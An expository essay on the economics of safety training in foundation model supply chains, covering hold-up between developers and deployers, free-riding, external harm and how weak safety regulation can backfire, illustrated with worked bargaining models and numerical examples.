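# Hold-up and underinvestment in safety training across foundation model supply chains

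## Foundation model supply chains and the hold-up problem

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots, that one company (the developer) trains and many other businesses (the deployers) adapt for their own products. Developers spend money on safety training, which is training and data work meant to stop a model from causing harm. Deployers also benefit from this work because a better-behaved model causes them fewer costly accidents. The developer has to recover its spending from what deployers pay for access.

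Hold-up, a problem economists have long studied, happens when one party has sunk money into a relationship and its partner uses that fact to take part of the return in later bargaining. An investor who expects this invests less. For foundation models, the worry is that developers do less safety training than they and their deployers would jointly want. Some formal models of AI supply chains bear on this worry, the newest from autumn 2026. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in the AI industry, so the case for it rests mostly on theory.

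### From the developer to the user

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a series of roles. The developer creates and trains the model. A deployer adapts it to a specific use, typically on a cloud company's infrastructure. A user gets output from the adapted product, and a recipient experiences the consequences without having helped produce them. There may be several deployers between the developer and the user, working in parallel or building on one another's work. The European Union's AI Act uses different names for these roles, which causes some confusion. It calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer".

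Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines several competing travel agencies that each want a chatbot to deal with customers. In one such case, a developer trains a language model, and a cloud company runs it on its servers. The agency writes instructions for the model, connects it to the booking system and perhaps trains it further on private records. When a traveller asks about cancellation terms, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. If the traveller acts on that advice and her family arrives to find no room, her relatives are recipients, and they have no contract with anyone in the chain.

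Knowledge about a model is spread across the supply chain. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations and many of the ways they fail, but not how others will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model in the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults introduced earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues are concerned with legal responsibility, but this division of knowledge also affects payment, because an agency that can't judge how much useful safety training went into a model will struggle to write a contract that pays for it.

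### What safety training costs, and who pays

The safety training methods are fairly standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Adversarial training uses prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples of good answers, including well-judged refusals. All three need computing time and data, which people can label by hand or another AI model can generate. Tsoy assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the number of data points, while each additional point reduces the probability of an accident by less than the one before. Tsoy models everyday behaviours, such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, but not catastrophic risks, so the results do not necessarily apply to those risks.

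The developer pays for training that improves the model for every deployer. A deployer can also pay for additional training, which helps only that deployer. Tsoy assumes, however, that each of the deployer's data points is more effective than one of the developer's because it fits the deployer's task better.

The accounts matter here. In Tsoy's model, the developer's profit consists of access fees, minus the cost of running the model and the cost of upstream safety training. A deployer's profit is its sales, minus production costs, the cost of safety accidents, the access fee and any safety training of its own. Accidents therefore cost the developer nothing directly in the basic version, either in reputation or in liability. Its reason to spend on safety is that deployers will pay more for access to a safer model. (Tsoy also works through a version in which the developer is liable for accidents,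 and finds it similar.)

The outcome then depends on how and when the two sides set the fee. In Tsoy's model, the developer first chooses its safety spending. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over the fee, which is charged either per token (a fragment of text, the usual unit of billing) or as a subscription. The deployers then decide on their own safety training and finally compete for customers.

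In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) model a developer and a deployer who agree how to divide revenue before the developer builds the model and the deployer improves it. In their example, the developer's share is 80%. The developer brings the model to a performance level of 21, the deployer raises it to 25, and they divide the revenue of 25, with 20 going to the developer and 5 to the deployer.

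Both sequences are assumptions, not findings about real contracts. In practice they probably mix, since a developer may be training its next model while customers are still paying under terms agreed for the last one. A small agency that pays a published price per token may not bargain, so the bargaining models presumably fit large customers best.

### How hold-up works

Hold-up can arise when an investment cannot be recovered and is worth more with one partner than with any other. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains how such an investment exposes its owner to a partner who reneges, and argues that this danger pushes firms towards common ownership. In the paper's example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine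 and $1,500 in running costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can plead hard times and cut the offer to almost $3,500, taking up to $2,000 a day from the owner.

At the outset, many bidders compete and either side can deal with somebody else. Once one party has made an investment specific to the other, the two depend on each other. Williamson (1985) called this change "the fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. How far safety training fits this description is open to dispute, because the same training may serve thousands of deployers.

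Sunk investments can cause harm because the parties often can't settle everything beforehand. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) bases a theory of the firm on investments that are too complex to describe in a contract or too hard for a court to verify, and on who decides whatever the contract leaves open. Safety training plausibly fits this description. A contract can name a quantity of data or a test score, but the travel agency cares about how the chatbot will respond to requests that nobody has thought of yet. Even a clear contract gives incomplete protection because, as Klein and colleagues note, a party can use the threat of delay during a lawsuit as bargaining leverage.

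The parties therefore bargain after the developer has invested. Each side compares a deal with no deal, and because the developer has spent the money either way, the deployer can get it to sign without compensating it for the spending. The deal still goes through and would look sensible to an observer. In Grossman and Hart's model, renegotiation is costless and the parties always make the best use of whatever investments they have made.

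A developer that expects to keep only part of the return on its investment will underinvest before any bargaining begins. It will stop spending when its share of the benefit from the next unit of investment no longer covers that unit's cost. This happens even when both sides act in good faith and split the return evenly. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) extended this reasoning to many people and assets, showing that ownership affects investment by determining whom each investor must later bargain with.

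Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 of the wider theory behind this prediction and described them as broadly supportive. The tests covered the general approach to contracts and firms in other industries, and did not measure how much developers of language models underinvest. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the two parties can keep investing until they agree on terms and both are sufficiently patient. This exception may be relevant because developers keep training their models while they negotiate with customers.

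### A worked illustration

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a developer spends s on safety training, and this adds 20√s to the joint value that it and one deployer obtain. The square root gives diminishing returns, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the added value.

The two firms' combined net gain is 20√s − s. One more unit of spending adds about 10/√s to the value, so more spending raises the net gain until 10/√s falls to 1, at s = 100. The training is then worth 200 and costs 100, for a net gain of 100.

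If the developer instead spends first and bargains afterwards, with each side getting half of the value, it receives 10√s but bears the whole cost s. Its return on one more unit of spending is 5/√s, so it stops at s = 25. The training is then worth 100 and the net gain is 75, of which the developer keeps 25 and the deployer 50. Spending falls by three quarters but the net gain falls by only one quarter, because the lost spending is the least productive.

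The developer could still spend 100, but its half of the 200 would only cover its costs, and the deployer would keep the whole net gain. If the two firms split the gain after subtracting the cost, the developer would choose to spend 100, because half of the net gain is largest where the whole net gain is largest. But the cost is already sunk when they bargain, so they split 20√s rather than 20√s − s.

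Both firms would be better off if the deployer paid 40 in advance, on condition that the developer spends 100, and they split the value equally as before. The developer would then end up with 40 instead of 25, and the deployer with 60 instead of 50. Any advance payment between 25 and 50 leaves both better off. But this arrangement doesn't work under an incomplete contract, because no one can verify that the developer spent 100 on training that works.

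The size of the loss depends heavily on the developer's bargaining share. A developer that obtains a fraction φ of the value chooses s = 100φ². With a share of 80%, it spends 64 and the net gain is 96, so little is lost. With a share of 20%, it spends 4 and the net gain falls to 36. Someone who thinks developers are strong bargainers can therefore accept the whole argument and still consider the problem minor.

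Making the deal earlier does not by itself solve the problem. If the two firms fix a fifty-fifty revenue share before any training starts, as they could in Laufer and colleagues' setting, the developer still pays the full cost for half the value and still chooses 25. But an earlier deal does let the firms consider how the share will affect investment when they choose it.

### Other causes of too little safety

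A low level of safety spending is weak evidence of hold-up, because at least three other causes produce the same thing.

Free-riding means investing less because someone else's investment will serve instead. If the illustration had ten deployers instead of one, each gaining 2√s from the same training, the total gain would still be 20√s and the best level of spending would still be 100. But a deployer paying for the training alone would consider only its own gain and stop at s = 1, and the other nine would add nothing because they benefit anyway. Spending falls short here even though nobody has exploited anyone's sunk cost, so a better contract between the developer and one deployer would not help much, but a scheme in which all ten contribute would. Deployers can also free-ride on the developer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, some resell the developer's work without improving it at all.

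External harm falls on people who are not party to any contract in the supply chain, such as the relatives without a hotel room. Suppose the training also prevents harm worth 10√s to these people. The total benefit is then 30√s, and the best level of spending is 225. A developer and a deployer that have completely overcome hold-up, perhaps because one company owns both, will still spend only 100. They have no reason to count the harm to outsiders unless liability, regulation or fear for their reputation gives them one.

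Customers may instead place little value on safety. If the training adds only 4√s, the two firms jointly want s = 4, so when the developer spends 4 there is no bargaining problem to fix. Independent testing might raise demand if buyers underrate safety because they cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one. If they judge safety correctly and still care little about it, the only remaining argument for more spending is harm to others.

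These causes can operate together, and a single remedy may address some but not others. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) formally separates two of them for platforms that host AI agents built by other firms. Builders underinvest partly because the platform can raise its fees afterwards, and partly because one builder's work makes other builders' agents more useful. The second part of the shortfall remains even when the builder's direct return is fully protected. A legal minimum level of safety is appealing partly because it would work against hold-up, free-riding and external harm alike. Tsoy finds that such minimums raise safety investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

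### Where opinions divide

The simplest explanation, which Tsoy's model supports, is that developers underinvest because deployers keep part of the gain. A second is that the shortfall comes from free-riding and harm to outsiders, with bargaining over sunk costs a side issue. A third, which Xie's model supports, is that deployers are the ones held up. After they build workflows and tool connections on a platform, its owner raises fees or sends them fewer tasks. (Xie calls these deployers "developers".) The fourth view is that there is little underinvestment to explain, because developers already earn a return on making models behave well when customers pay for it.

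Much of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers disagree about whether safety training is tied to particular customers and whether it survives their fine-tuning, since a developer that can't sell the same work elsewhere is in a weaker bargaining position. They also disagree about who keeps the gains from safety training at the prices developers charge for access through an API, the software interface deployers use to reach a model. Other disputes concern whether contracts and licences can secure payment for a quality that courts can hardly verify, and whether common ownership of developer and deployer would raise safety spending or only weaken another party's incentive to invest.

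## The view that developers underinvest because deployers share the gains

Tsoy's October 2026 model mostly supports the view that developers do too little safety training because deployers keep part of the gain. But in the model, deployers can do the missing training themselves, so the developer's shortfall may at first waste money without reducing safety.

### The four stages

The developer first chooses n, the number of data points in its safety training, and then bargains over fees with m deployers. Tsoy counts the model's baseline safety as one of these points, so the developer pays for n − 1. Each deployer then adds k data points for its own version of the model. Finally, the deployers compete by choosing how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

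A deployer's safety level is n^ρ + k, where n is the number of data points in the developer's general training and k is the number from the deployer's own task. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data transfer to that task. At ρ = ½, 25 points of general training add as much safety to a travel agency's chatbot as 5 points from the agency's own booking disputes. Accidents cost the agency b/(n^ρ + k)^β per unit sold, where b is the accident cost at baseline safety and β measures how quickly more data reduce that cost.

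How much safety a deployer wants depends on A, the amount of profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one, and on λ, what it pays for a data point. Weighing accidents against data gives a target level of safety:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer adds exactly enough training to reach the target k_m, and adds nothing if the developer's training already reaches it. Below the target, more training by the developer therefore reduces the data deployers have to buy without making the product any safer.

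Deployers have a protection that the developer lacks, because they invest after the fee is settled and the developer can't raise it in response.

### How the fee leaves the developer short

The symbol φ is again the developer's bargaining share. With several deployers, Tsoy uses the standard Nash-in-Nash approach, in which each developer and deployer negotiate their own deal while treating all other deals as fixed. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014) showed in *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining* that rounds of offers and counter-offers can lead to this outcome under certain conditions, even if a firm coordinates all its negotiations.

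When the developer signs a travel agency, it gains the fee minus the cost of running the model for that agency. The cost of the safety training is already sunk, so it doesn't affect this gain. The agency gains what the model saves it in production costs, minus the cost of accidents and of its own added data. Under a subscription, the fee therefore covers the running costs plus a fraction φ of the agency's gain, but includes nothing specifically for the training, which is the hold-up problem.

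The developer foresees all this when it chooses n. Under subscription fees, its choice is the smaller of two thresholds (and never less than the baseline of 1):

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

Here λ_p is the developer's own cost per data point. The threshold n_s applies while deployers are still adding data, and n_b applies once they have stopped. Accident costs don't appear in n_s. As long as deployers add data to reach the same target, the developer is in effect selling them savings on data, so n_s depends on how much their own data would cost.

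Suppose the whole industry could agree on how much the developer should train, with deployers still topping up to k_m. The agreed amount would be n_s with φ replaced by 1, since every dollar saved would count, whoever received it. The developer therefore supplies only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of that amount. With half the bargaining gain and ρ = ½, it supplies a quarter. At ρ = 0.8 it supplies about 3%, because returns on widely useful data diminish slowly, so a cut in the developer's share greatly reduces how much it trains.

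That fraction doesn't depend on the number of deployers, so leaving aside the baseline, a developer with one customer would fall short by the same proportion as a developer with fifty. The cause of the shortfall in this part of the model is hold-up, although Tsoy calls it a collective-action problem and doesn't use the word "hold-up". The number of deployers matters more when they try to fix the shortfall.

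### Ten deployers

Suppose ten travel agencies pay subscription fees, with φ = ρ = ½, β = 1 and bA = 36, and every data point costs 1 no matter who buys it. An agency with safety level s then loses 36/s to accidents, and reaching that level with its own data would cost s. The sum of these two amounts is lowest at s = 6, so k_m = 6.

After n points of developer training, one more point replaces 1/(2√n) of a point of each agency's own data. Across ten agencies that saves 5/√n, and the developer receives half of the saving in fees. It stops training at n = 6.25, where its share, 2.5/√n, has fallen to 1, the cost of another point. The training is then worth 2.5 points to each agency, and each buys another 3.5 to reach 6.

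If the developer had collected the whole saving, it would have continued until 5/√n equalled 1, at n = 25. Each agency would then have needed only one point of its own.

The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, but the bargained outcome costs about 18% more. In that outcome the developer spends 5.25 and the ten agencies spend 35 between them, for a total of 40.25. At n = 25 the developer spends 24 and the agencies spend 10, for a total of 34. Hold-up raises the cost because the agencies each pay for work that the developer could have done once.

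The agencies would be willing to pay to change this. Raising n from 6.25 to 25 saves each of them 2.5 on data, of which 1.25 goes to the developer through a higher fee, so the agencies gain 12.5 as a group. The developer also collects an extra 12.5 but spends an extra 18.75, which leaves it 6.25 worse off. Any joint payment between 6.25 and 12.5, conditional on the developer raising n to 25, would benefit everyone.

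One-to-one bargaining over fees can't produce this payment. An agency negotiates with the developer after n is fixed, so neither has a reason to discuss a different amount. Bargaining earlier would help a little if a contract could specify the training. But a single agency gains only 1.25 from raising n to 25, far less than the 6.25 the developer needs. An agency acting alone would pay for an increase only to about n = 7.6, and it would gain more if the other nine paid and it didn't.

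A large customer might overcome the free-riding problem. Inderst and Wey (2010) note in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* that many buyers tend to free-ride when a supplier needs funding for an investment, and that a dominant buyer can sometimes overcome this. Agencies that tried to organise payments among themselves could also face a legal problem. Collard-Wexler and colleagues point out that side payments between firms on the same side of a market would generally violate antitrust law.

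### When deployers stop adding their own

With 100 agencies and bA still at 36, the developer's training produces savings for so many customers that even half of the total justifies a lot of training. The developer trains past the agencies' target of 6, so they buy no data. The threshold n_b now applies, giving n of about 93 and a safety level of about 9.7.

With φ = 1, the developer would instead choose n of about 148, for a safety level of about 12.2. In this case nobody makes up the shortfall, so accidents cost each agency about 3.7 instead of 3.0, and the chatbot's users get more bad advice.

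Safety can start to suffer a little before the agencies stop their own training entirely. In this example, a developer with φ = 1 would train past 6 once it had more than 12 customers, whereas one with φ = ½ would need more than 24. With 20 agencies and φ = ½, each agency still adds one point and safety stays at 6, although a fully paid developer would have raised it to about 7.1. Hold-up therefore wastes money without lowering safety until there are enough deployers for a fully paid developer to make their own training unnecessary.

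When a developer spends less on safety training than its customers would like, their products may not be less safe, because the customers can make up the difference with their own training. This weakens the simple version of the view, especially for specialised businesses with good data, which are likely to do much of the training anyway. It applies less to a small business that uses a model as it comes and couldn't train it further. Tsoy's analysis leaves out this limit because it assumes that deployers can always buy another data point at the same price.

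Holding bA fixed also makes the case with 100 agencies look too favorable. In the model, A shrinks as more firms divide up the market, because each sells less and has less to lose from a rise in costs. If the agencies' products are moderately similar (a value of ½ on the scale explained below), keeping bA at 36 requires a market about seven times as large. With the original market, the agencies' own target falls to 2.2 and the safety level is about 5.0, lower than with ten agencies. Adding customers therefore improves safety if they bring new demand, but may not if they only split the existing demand.

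### Tokens or a subscription

In Tsoy's model, developers do more safety training when they charge a subscription fee than when they charge by the token. A token fee makes every answer more expensive for the agency, so it serves fewer customers and loses some to its rivals, whereas a subscription fee doesn't affect how much it produces. An agency paying by the token therefore loses more from a higher fee than the developer gains, and the two settle on a fee that earns the developer less than a subscription would, which gives it less reason to invest in safety training.

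The size of the effect depends on γ, which measures how similar the deployers' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Under token fees, the developer's bargaining share φ is in effect multiplied by

1 − γ²(m−1) / (2(2+γ(m−2)))

If the agencies' products are unrelated, the developer receives a dollar for every dollar an agency loses, and the form of the fee makes no difference. With ten agencies and γ = ½, the developer receives only about $0.81 for each dollar an agency loses. The developer then trains to n = 4.1 instead of 6.25, and the total cost of reaching the same safety level rises from 40.25 to about 42.8. If the agencies were close to identical, n would fall to about 1.9.

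Under what Tsoy calls a subscription, the deployer pays the running cost of every token it uses, plus a fixed sum. The model doesn't cover a true flat rate, which would make extra use free to the deployer, or allow the developer to influence how many tokens a task takes. Feng and Stiller (2026) study that influence in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, for models whose hidden reasoning is billed to customers. They find that metered prices can encourage a provider to generate too much reasoning, while fixed prices can hold back computation worth its cost. An agency choosing between the two kinds of fee would have to consider the effects on both safety training and reasoning, since the fee that is best for safety training could be the worse one for reasoning.

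The bargaining theory also fits Tsoy's subscription better than the token fee. Collard-Wexler and colleagues derive their results for lump-sum payments, and they exclude some settings in which firms agree on a price per unit and then compete for consumers.

Other research also finds that the form of payment affects investment. In *The Impact of Contracts and Competition on Upstream Innovation*, Wang and Shin (2014) compared contracts between a supplier that invests in quality and a manufacturer that sells the product. A plain wholesale price per unit could lead to too little investment. A share of the manufacturer's revenue, combined with a wholesale price that the supplier sets, led to the joint optimum. But when innovation was cheap, the manufacturer could earn more by offering a price that depended on quality. In all these contracts the firms agree on terms before the supplier invests,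 so they avoid the timing that causes the problem in Tsoy's model.

### Deployers can also spend too much

Competition between deployers, however, encourages investment in safety. When a travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it wins customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency, but mostly a transfer within the industry. Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

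For the ten agencies, with γ = ½, a rise in one agency's costs reduces industry profit by only a quarter as much as it reduces the agency's own. Full coordination would lower the safety level from 6 to about 3.6, and the developer would do all the training, with n of about 12.7. So the developer still trains less than is best for the industry, even though the finished chatbots are safer than is best for it.

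Whether this much safety is excessive also depends on the customers. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds their gains from lower prices and greater output, though the main version leaves out any harm that accidents do to them. By this measure, the ideal safety level in this example is about 5.8, very close to the 6 that the market provides, but the market divides the work badly, since the developer should again train to 25.

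With 100 agencies, bA = 36 and the same γ, the developer trains to 93. That is more than the level that would maximize industry profit (about 14) but less than the level that would maximize market welfare (about 125), so whether the developer underinvests depends on which standard is used. The φ = 1 outcome of 148 is above both levels because it reflects what agencies would pay to get ahead of one another. Comparing 93 with 148 shows how weak bargaining power affects the developer's choice, but 148 isn't an ideal amount of training.

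*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which a provider sets its prices for fine-tuning and use before two deployers choose how much data to train on. Stronger competition on quality makes the deployers use more data. It also lowers their profits, raises the provider's and always benefits consumers. Stronger competition on price makes the deployers use less data, because each improvement then earns them less. The analysis concerns quality in general and holds the underlying model's quality constant, so it supports the point about deployers but does not address whether developers underinvest.

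### Where the bargaining share comes from

Everything so far treats φ as a fixed number. Tsoy doesn't estimate it from data, and there are good reasons to think it depends on who is bargaining.

Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo (2007), in *Buyer power and quality improvements*, derive each firm's share of the profit from market conditions. A producer first sinks money into quality, and two retailers then make take-it-or-leave-it offers to the producer. Each retailer gets what it adds to total profit. If the product would earn 100 through both retailers and 80 through either one alone, each retailer gets 20 and the producer keeps 60. If the retailers serve separate customers, so that one alone would earn 50, each gets 50 and the producer gets nothing towards its investment. A producer that expects this invests less, so the retailers can end up worse off even with a larger share, because the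 total is smaller.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer has a strong bargaining position with ten near-identical travel agencies and a weaker one with businesses in unrelated trades. In Tsoy's model, however, greater similarity between deployers does not change φ and, under token fees, reduces the developer's training.

Inderst and Wey raise a more serious difficulty. An investor cares about its share of the extra profit from investing more, which may be quite different from its share of total profit. In their model, a large buyer has a better alternative to dealing with the supplier than a small buyer does, because it can spread the fixed cost of switching over more sales. Once that alternative is worth more than the buyer would otherwise get from bargaining, the supplier has to match it and can keep everything above it. The supplier earns less overall but receives the full value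 of any further improvement. They mainly analyze investments that cut costs, but they extend the analysis to quality.

If each of the ten agencies had a good alternative of this kind, whose value didn't depend on n, the developer would collect the whole saving from each extra data point and train to 25, unlike in Tsoy's result. Tsoy also considers rival developers and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) as alternatives for deployers, but subtracts the value of the alternative first and splits what remains. Competition then lowers the developer's fees but doesn't change its training, provided the developer stays in business.

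Which treatment is more accurate depends on how real negotiations go. Large customers seem to have some leverage, since The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that both companies offer them discounts, but discounts are compatible with either account. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether a customer's fee rises by the full value of a safety improvement or only by part of it.

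Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019), in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, criticize Nash-in-Nash bargaining for having firms behave as if they were bargaining against themselves. A developer that considered how one deal affects its position in the next might obtain a different share of the gains.

### The other assumptions

The assumption that accidents cost the developer nothing directly roughly describes the law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), product-liability rules reach the provider of a defective model "only with difficulty". When Tsoy moves part of the deployers' liability to the developer, training and profits stay the same, because the developer charges higher fees to cover it. Adding new liability makes safety training more valuable but also makes the whole business less profitable, and the second effect outweighs the first if most of the new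 costs come from accidents that training can't prevent.

Developers have a harder time passing on reputational losses. If a travel agency's chatbot makes the news for a safety failure, the developer may sell less to hospitals and banks, and the agency's fee probably won't cover the loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the risk of losing users' trust could give developers stronger reasons to invest than short-term competition implies. Ignoring reputation therefore probably overstates how much developers underinvest.

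The assumption that all deployers are alike is fairly harmless. Tsoy also analyzes a version in which their costs differ, and under subscription fees the developer's choice doesn't change as long as every deployer still adds some data. If bargaining shares differed too, the same reasoning implies that only their average would matter, so one hard-bargaining deployer among ten would have little effect.

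The argument depends on Tsoy's assumption that the model isn't disruptive, meaning that AI gives a deployer only a modest cost advantage. A travel agency that refuses the developer's terms can then carry on without AI. If refusing would force it to close, its bargaining position would be much weaker. The deployers' safety target would stay the same but the developer's choice would change, and Tsoy doesn't work out by how much. The assumption also requires the cost of skipping safety training to be small, which fits a travel agency better than a business that one bad answer could ruin.

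Rivalry between developers could also matter apart from its effect on fees. Tsoy's developers don't race to release AI models, but the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals, and may therefore welcome rules that bind them all. A developer in that position might cut its training below n_s even if its customers paid for all of it.

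Finally, the model leaves out catastrophic risks. The accidents it covers cost the deployer money, which is why a deployer will pay for a safer foundation model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. A travel agency will not pay a higher fee to avoid a harm that costs it nothing, so even a developer with all the bargaining power could not charge the agency for preventing such harms.

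## The view that the shortfall comes from free-riding and outside harm

A developer and a deployer can avoid hold-up by agreeing how to divide the money before either invests, and then keeping to the agreement. They may still invest too little in safety, because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit, and neither has a reason to count harm to people outside the deal.

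### Agreeing on a share first

Laufer and colleagues model such an agreement in *Fine-Tuning Games*, where the two firms settle δ, the developer's share of the revenue, before either invests. Neither firm can reopen the deal, so there is no hold-up. The model is about a product's performance, but the same reasoning applies to safety if customers pay more for a safer product.

Suppose revenue equals the total units of safety in the product, and each firm's cost is the square of the units it contributes. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, and the deployer receives the rest. The developer adds safety until its marginal cost reaches δ, which happens at δ/2 units. The deployer stops at (1 − δ)/2 for the same reason. The total is ½ for any δ, because raising one firm's share increases its contribution by as much as it reduces the other's.

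The two firms gain the most together, 0.5, when each contributes ½, for a total of 1. Under an equal split of revenue, each contributes ¼ and earns about 0.19, for a joint gain of 0.375. Giving the developer the whole return fixes the problem if only the developer invests. When both invest, no division of revenue can fix it, because each firm would need to receive the whole of every extra dollar.

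This result depends on there being one deployer with the same costs as the developer. Suppose instead that ten deployers each earn revenue from their own product, and the developer's work improves all ten. An equal split leads the developer to contribute 2.5 units, half the ideal amount. If the developer received about 91% of the revenue, the firms would obtain about 92% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 75% in the best case with one deployer, although few travel agencies would agree to give up that much of their chatbot revenue. A suitable revenue share can therefore bring the firms much closer to the largest possible joint gain when a model is widely sold than when it is built with a single partner.

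Laufer and colleagues divide deployers into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling a product, free-riders sell a product without improving the model, and abstainers make no deal and leave their market unserved. In a broad class of cases, they can predict a deployer's choice from the level and slope of its costs and revenue at the starting point.

With squared costs, the first bit of safety work costs almost nothing, so every deployer contributes something. But if a travel agency had to spend at least 0.6 on every unit, perhaps because it needs annotators who know the travel business, its half of the revenue wouldn't cover the cost and it would add nothing. That would be wasteful, since each unit is worth 1 to the two firms together. If each unit cost 1.2, free-riding would be the right choice for both firms. So a deployer may add no safety work even when nothing has gone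 wrong.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety before the firms invest. The minimum can apply to the developer's model, the deployer's finished product or both. If either firm can't make a profit under the rule, it withdraws and neither earns anything. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reports the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 and quotes Laufer as saying that a rule aimed only at deployers helps the developer "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist".

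The single-deployer example, with an equal split and total safety of 0.5, shows how. Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. Before the rule, the deployer would add 0.25 whatever the developer did. Under the rule, it has to fill any gap below 0.4. If the developer cuts its contribution from 0.25 to nothing, total safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, which costs the developer 0.05 in revenue and saves it 0.0625 in costs. The developer therefore stops contributing, and the deployer's profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.04.

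Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer still exploits it. With a floor of 0.8 on the deployer alone, the developer contributes about 0.17, just enough to keep the deployer in business. The deployer contributes the rest and breaks even, while the developer's profit roughly doubles.

The main example in the paper uses the same scaling and adds performance as a separate quality that earns and costs as much as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved it for 105,651 combinations of the two floors. The costs, the revenue and the equal split are the same in every combination, so they searched finely but within one kind of market.

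Their theorem is better evidence that the effect is general. When costs are quadratic and each firm would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak floor on the deployer that lowers safety. This holds even if safety work makes performance moderately more expensive. A floor that targets only the developer never has this effect.

A developer with a larger share of the revenue has more to gain from a weak rule. With a 20% share, it stops contributing only if the floor is between 0.45 and 0.5, while with 80% it cuts back once the floor passes about 0.3. In the hold-up models, a larger developer share made the shortfall smaller. Someone who expects developers to bargain well therefore has less reason to worry about hold-up and more reason to worry about badly placed regulation.

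Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate the share after learning of the rule but before investing. They solved 49,686 games with different shares and floors, and found that floors could backfire under each of three standard ways of choosing the share. But in the safety-only example, negotiation makes the effect rarer and milder. If the firms choose the share that maximises their joint gain, they respond to a floor of 0.4 by cutting the developer's share to just under 0.4, where the developer no longer gains by stopping work, and safety stays at 0.5. A floor of 0.49, which Laufer and colleagues work through, still backfires, but safety falls only to 0.49. The larger losses therefore require a share that the firms can't easily change.

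More fundamentally, deployers may be unable to replace the developer's work at all. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer describes a software company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes. The developer handles training, general evaluation and safeguards, and the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. He compares regulating only the software company to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers.

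But Laufer also says that the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. This doesn't fit well with a model that adds the two firms' contributions together. If a product needs work from both firms to meet the standard, a developer that stops contributing makes it unsellable and loses revenue. Backfiring is more plausible for problems that either firm could fix, such as toxic language, than for hidden flaws that only the developer could correct.

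Even when either firm could do the work, the danger comes from floors set at or just below the level the market already provides. Regulators could easily set such a floor by writing existing good practice into law.

### Floors for both firms

If the regulator requires the developer to contribute at least 0.4 and the finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.8, each firm contributes 0.4. Safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each firm earns 0.24 instead of about 0.19. Minimums of 0.5 and 1 would bring them to the joint optimum, where each earns 0.25.

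Without regulation, each firm stops when its half of the revenue from another unit of work just covers the cost. If a rule makes both do slightly more, each also receives half the revenue from the other's extra work without paying for it, so both gain. Laufer and colleagues prove that a small increase benefits both firms for any division of revenue in which each gets something, with one exception. If safety and performance work greatly reduce each other's costs, the market may already encourage enough of both, and the increase may not raise profits.

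The firms can't achieve this with a verbal promise. Once the developer has contributed 0.4, the deployer earns about 0.26 by adding 0.25, compared with 0.24 if it adds the promised 0.4. The developer expects this, so it doesn't contribute 0.4. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of a binding commitment might explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Companies could have other motives, including a wish to burden smaller competitors.

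A token requirement for the developer wouldn't be enough. If the regulator requires 0.1 from the developer and 0.4 in the finished product, the developer drops to 0.1 and safety still falls to 0.4. A demanding rule for the developer alone raises safety but reduces the developer's profit. With a floor of 0.4, for example, total safety is 0.65 and the deployer earns more than before.

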